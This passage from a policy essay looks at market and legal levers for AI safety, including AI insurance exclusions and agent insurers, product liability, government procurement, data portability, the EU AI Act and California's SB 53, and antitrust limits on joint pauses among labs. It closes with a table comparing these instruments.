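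The new insurance exclusions don't reward safer labs because they apply to generative AI whichever lab made it. A company that picks the most careful lab loses as much cover as one that picks the least careful. Losing cover gives the company more reason to avoid accidents but doesn't help it work out which model would cause fewer. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, wants more nuanced wording and warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

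Some companies sell insurance that depends on how an agent behaves. AIUC plans to make insurance for agents as common as cyber insurance, and one of its founders predicted that the market would be worth $500 billion (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs says its AIUC-1 certificate persuaded "leading insurers" to cover its agents (InsurTech Insights, *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). None of these companies has published claims data showing that safer agents get lower premiums.

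Cyber insurance began in a similar way. Lyons recalls that about 20 years ago, insurers discovered their old policies were covering hacking losses that they had never priced. They excluded those losses and then sold separate policies for them. If AI insurance follows the same course, premiums that reflect risk may come later. Insurers paid for crash tests because they were already paying for the crashes. Insurers that exclude AI losses have much less reason to find out which models are safe.

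### Liability for harm to others

Insurance covers outsiders' losses only to the extent that someone is legally liable for them. The safeguard described earlier costs a lab $300,000 per customer and prevents an expected $50,000 of harm to the customer and $950,000 to other people. No customer would pay for it. But if courts made the customer or the lab pay for just over a quarter of the outsiders' losses, the safeguard would save the two of them an expected $300,000, enough to cover its cost.

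European law is moving slightly in this direction. Revised EU product liability rules, which apply to products that come on the market after December 9, 2026, cover software, including AI. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data from a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, which may be difficult if a criminal used the model or if nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted as it did.

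Liability also deters a lab less when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets. Suppose a lab with $200 billion in assets has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the lab can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. A lab that cares only about profit will therefore take into account only 2% of the expected harm.

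Compulsory insurance would normally close this gap, because insurers would have to pay for the harm and would charge labs for the risk. But Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors about insurers' capacity, which suggests that there may be no insurer for the worst harms. The nuclear industry has the same problem. American law requires nuclear plant operators to buy private insurance and to share the cost of a large accident with one another, but it also caps what they owe. A comparable scheme for AI would give labs a reason to watch each other, although most of the cost of a catastrophe would still fall on the victims and the public.

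This difficulty also applies to Choi and colleagues' condition, under which a lab that pays for only part of the harm can still choose the right release date. The share the lab should pay depends on how large the harm would be, which nobody knows in advance.

### Governments as customers

A government that buys AI has reasons a bank doesn't have to care about harm to outsiders. If a model helps somebody attack a power grid, the government has to deal with the emergency and answer to voters. A government is also often a large enough customer that a lab will change its product to make the sale. Since a lab usually sells much the same model to everyone, a safeguard it adds to win a government contract can protect people who have nothing to do with the purchase.

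Euro NCAP's secretary general, van Ratingen, pointed to Sweden's rules for buying government vehicles and a Danish tax incentive as ways for states to promote safer cars. Similar rules for AI would need a safety rating to refer to, because an official can easily require five stars in a tender but would struggle to specify what makes an AI model safe.

A buyer's rules affect only the suppliers that want its business. Suppose a government requires outside testing that would cost a lab $50 million a year. A lab that makes $200 million in profit from government contracts will agree to the tests, but one that makes only $30 million will give up the contracts and keep selling an untested model to everyone else.

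A government can also use its purchasing power against safety, so a safeguard that depends on its purchasing rules lasts only as long as the government wants it. In its dispute with Anthropic, for example, the Pentagon wanted the limits on the model's use removed.

### Making it easier to leave

Portability rules require suppliers to let customers take their data and settings elsewhere. The EU's Data Act has required this of cloud services since September 2025, and from January 2027 it bans switching charges. It probably covers many AI assistants, because companies use them as online services.

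To switch agents, the bank would want its prompts, the agent's stored memory, the list of permissions and above all its test cases and log of past mistakes, in a form that another lab's agent could use. These are more useful to move than documents. Testing is a large part of the cost of switching, and good records would shorten the testing, but no rule can transfer the bank's experience of how the old agent tends to fail.

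Lower switching costs make labs compete harder on whatever customers can see and care about. If the bank can compare failure rates, its supplier must stay nearly as safe as the safest rival. If the bank can compare only speed and price, easier switching penalizes slow or expensive labs more, and careful testing can make a lab both. A government that wants portability to help safety should therefore introduce ratings or incident reports before portability, or at least alongside it. Portability does not address harm that falls only on third parties.

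### Legal minimum standards

A minimum standard doesn't depend on customers. The law sets requirements, an authority checks that labs meet them, and a lab that falls short has to pay a fine or withdraw its model. Since every lab has to meet the same requirements, a careful lab no longer loses business by meeting them.

Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements, and by December some of these requirements were in force. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this raises the minimum standard for all these developers at once. California's SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a safety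 framework, follow it and report critical incidents. A similar law in New York is due to take effect in January 2027.

The EU can impose much larger fines than California. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic brought in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at that rate.

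These laws mostly require labs to assess risks, write down what they will do and report failures. None sets a numerical limit on risk. A lab with a weak framework can comply with California's law if it publishes the framework and follows it. Amodei's proposal to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would be stricter, because an inspector could check whether a lab had waited.

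Standards can also fail to improve safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak requirement that applies only to the finished product can lead the lab to do less on safety. Standards don't bind labs in countries that haven't adopted them, and regulators can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Legislators have to decide what to require while the evidence about the risks is still poor.

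### Agreements among labs

Labs could instead set rules for themselves, and do so faster than a parliament would. As in the two-lab example, each lab may prefer that all wait rather than all rush, and an agreement is the obvious way to get there. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists joint measures such as testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, and stopping development when a model crosses a danger threshold.

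Some of this happens already. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share some safety information. That year OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, but only those already public. Felstead suggests they may have left out unreleased models because they feared the competition authorities.

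The fear comes from the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. An agreement to share test methods would probably pass. A joint pause is much harder to defend. Two labs that agree to hold back a product for six months look much like a cartel to customers, because they are restricting output, a classic antitrust offence.

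The law has a serious rationale, because labs allowed to agree to slow down for safety could also use the agreement to protect their prices or keep out a newcomer, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an association of engineers, which had argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that whether competition is good for safety is a question for Congress. A joint pause might therefore fail even under the rule of reason if its only justification is that competition is dangerous.

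Felstead offers several replies. A law that already protects joint research excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could amend it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. Congress could also create an exemption like the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The competition authorities could issue new guidelines to replace those they withdrew in December 2024, or approve particular plans that labs submit in advance.

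The proposals for Congress look stronger than the rest because of the 1978 decision. Guidelines would reassure labs that want to share test results, but they don't bind the courts or stop a private company from suing. An exemption for pauses would need an outside body to confirm that the danger was real and to end the pause once the danger passed, so the agreement would begin to resemble regulation.

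A law binds labs that would never have signed an agreement, and nobody can sue them under the Sherman Act for obeying it. An agreement can cross borders without a treaty, but it covers only the labs that sign it. An agreement between only two labs would therefore do little to prevent misuse, though it could still reduce the danger of losing control of AI systems.

| Instrument | Buyer-borne harm | Third-party harm | Hidden quality | Lock-in |
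|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Reduce it if tests resemble real work | Only if the top grade requires protection of outsiders | Reveal how a model behaves, not how a lab works | Help mainly before the first purchase |
| Certification | Partly | Little so far | Depends on what the supplier submits | No effect |
| Contract terms | Shift it to the lab, up to a limit | Little | Incident notice helps if the lab complies | Can include help with leaving |
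| Liability and insurance | Reward safety if premiums vary by model | Up to what courts award and the lab can pay | Insurers learn from many customers' claims | A high premium is a reason to leave |
| Public procurement | Reduces it for the government | Can reduce or increase it | A large buyer can insist on tests | Can require an easy exit |
| Portability rules | Help if buyers can compare safety | No direct effect | No effect | Reduce it |
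| Minimum standards | Reduce it | Reduce it where the law applies and authorities enforce it | Inspectors can see what buyers can't | Work even if customers can't leave |
| Agreements among labs | Some benefit from shared methods | Reduce it among the labs that join | Inform other labs more than buyers | No effect, but a joint pause removes the head start |
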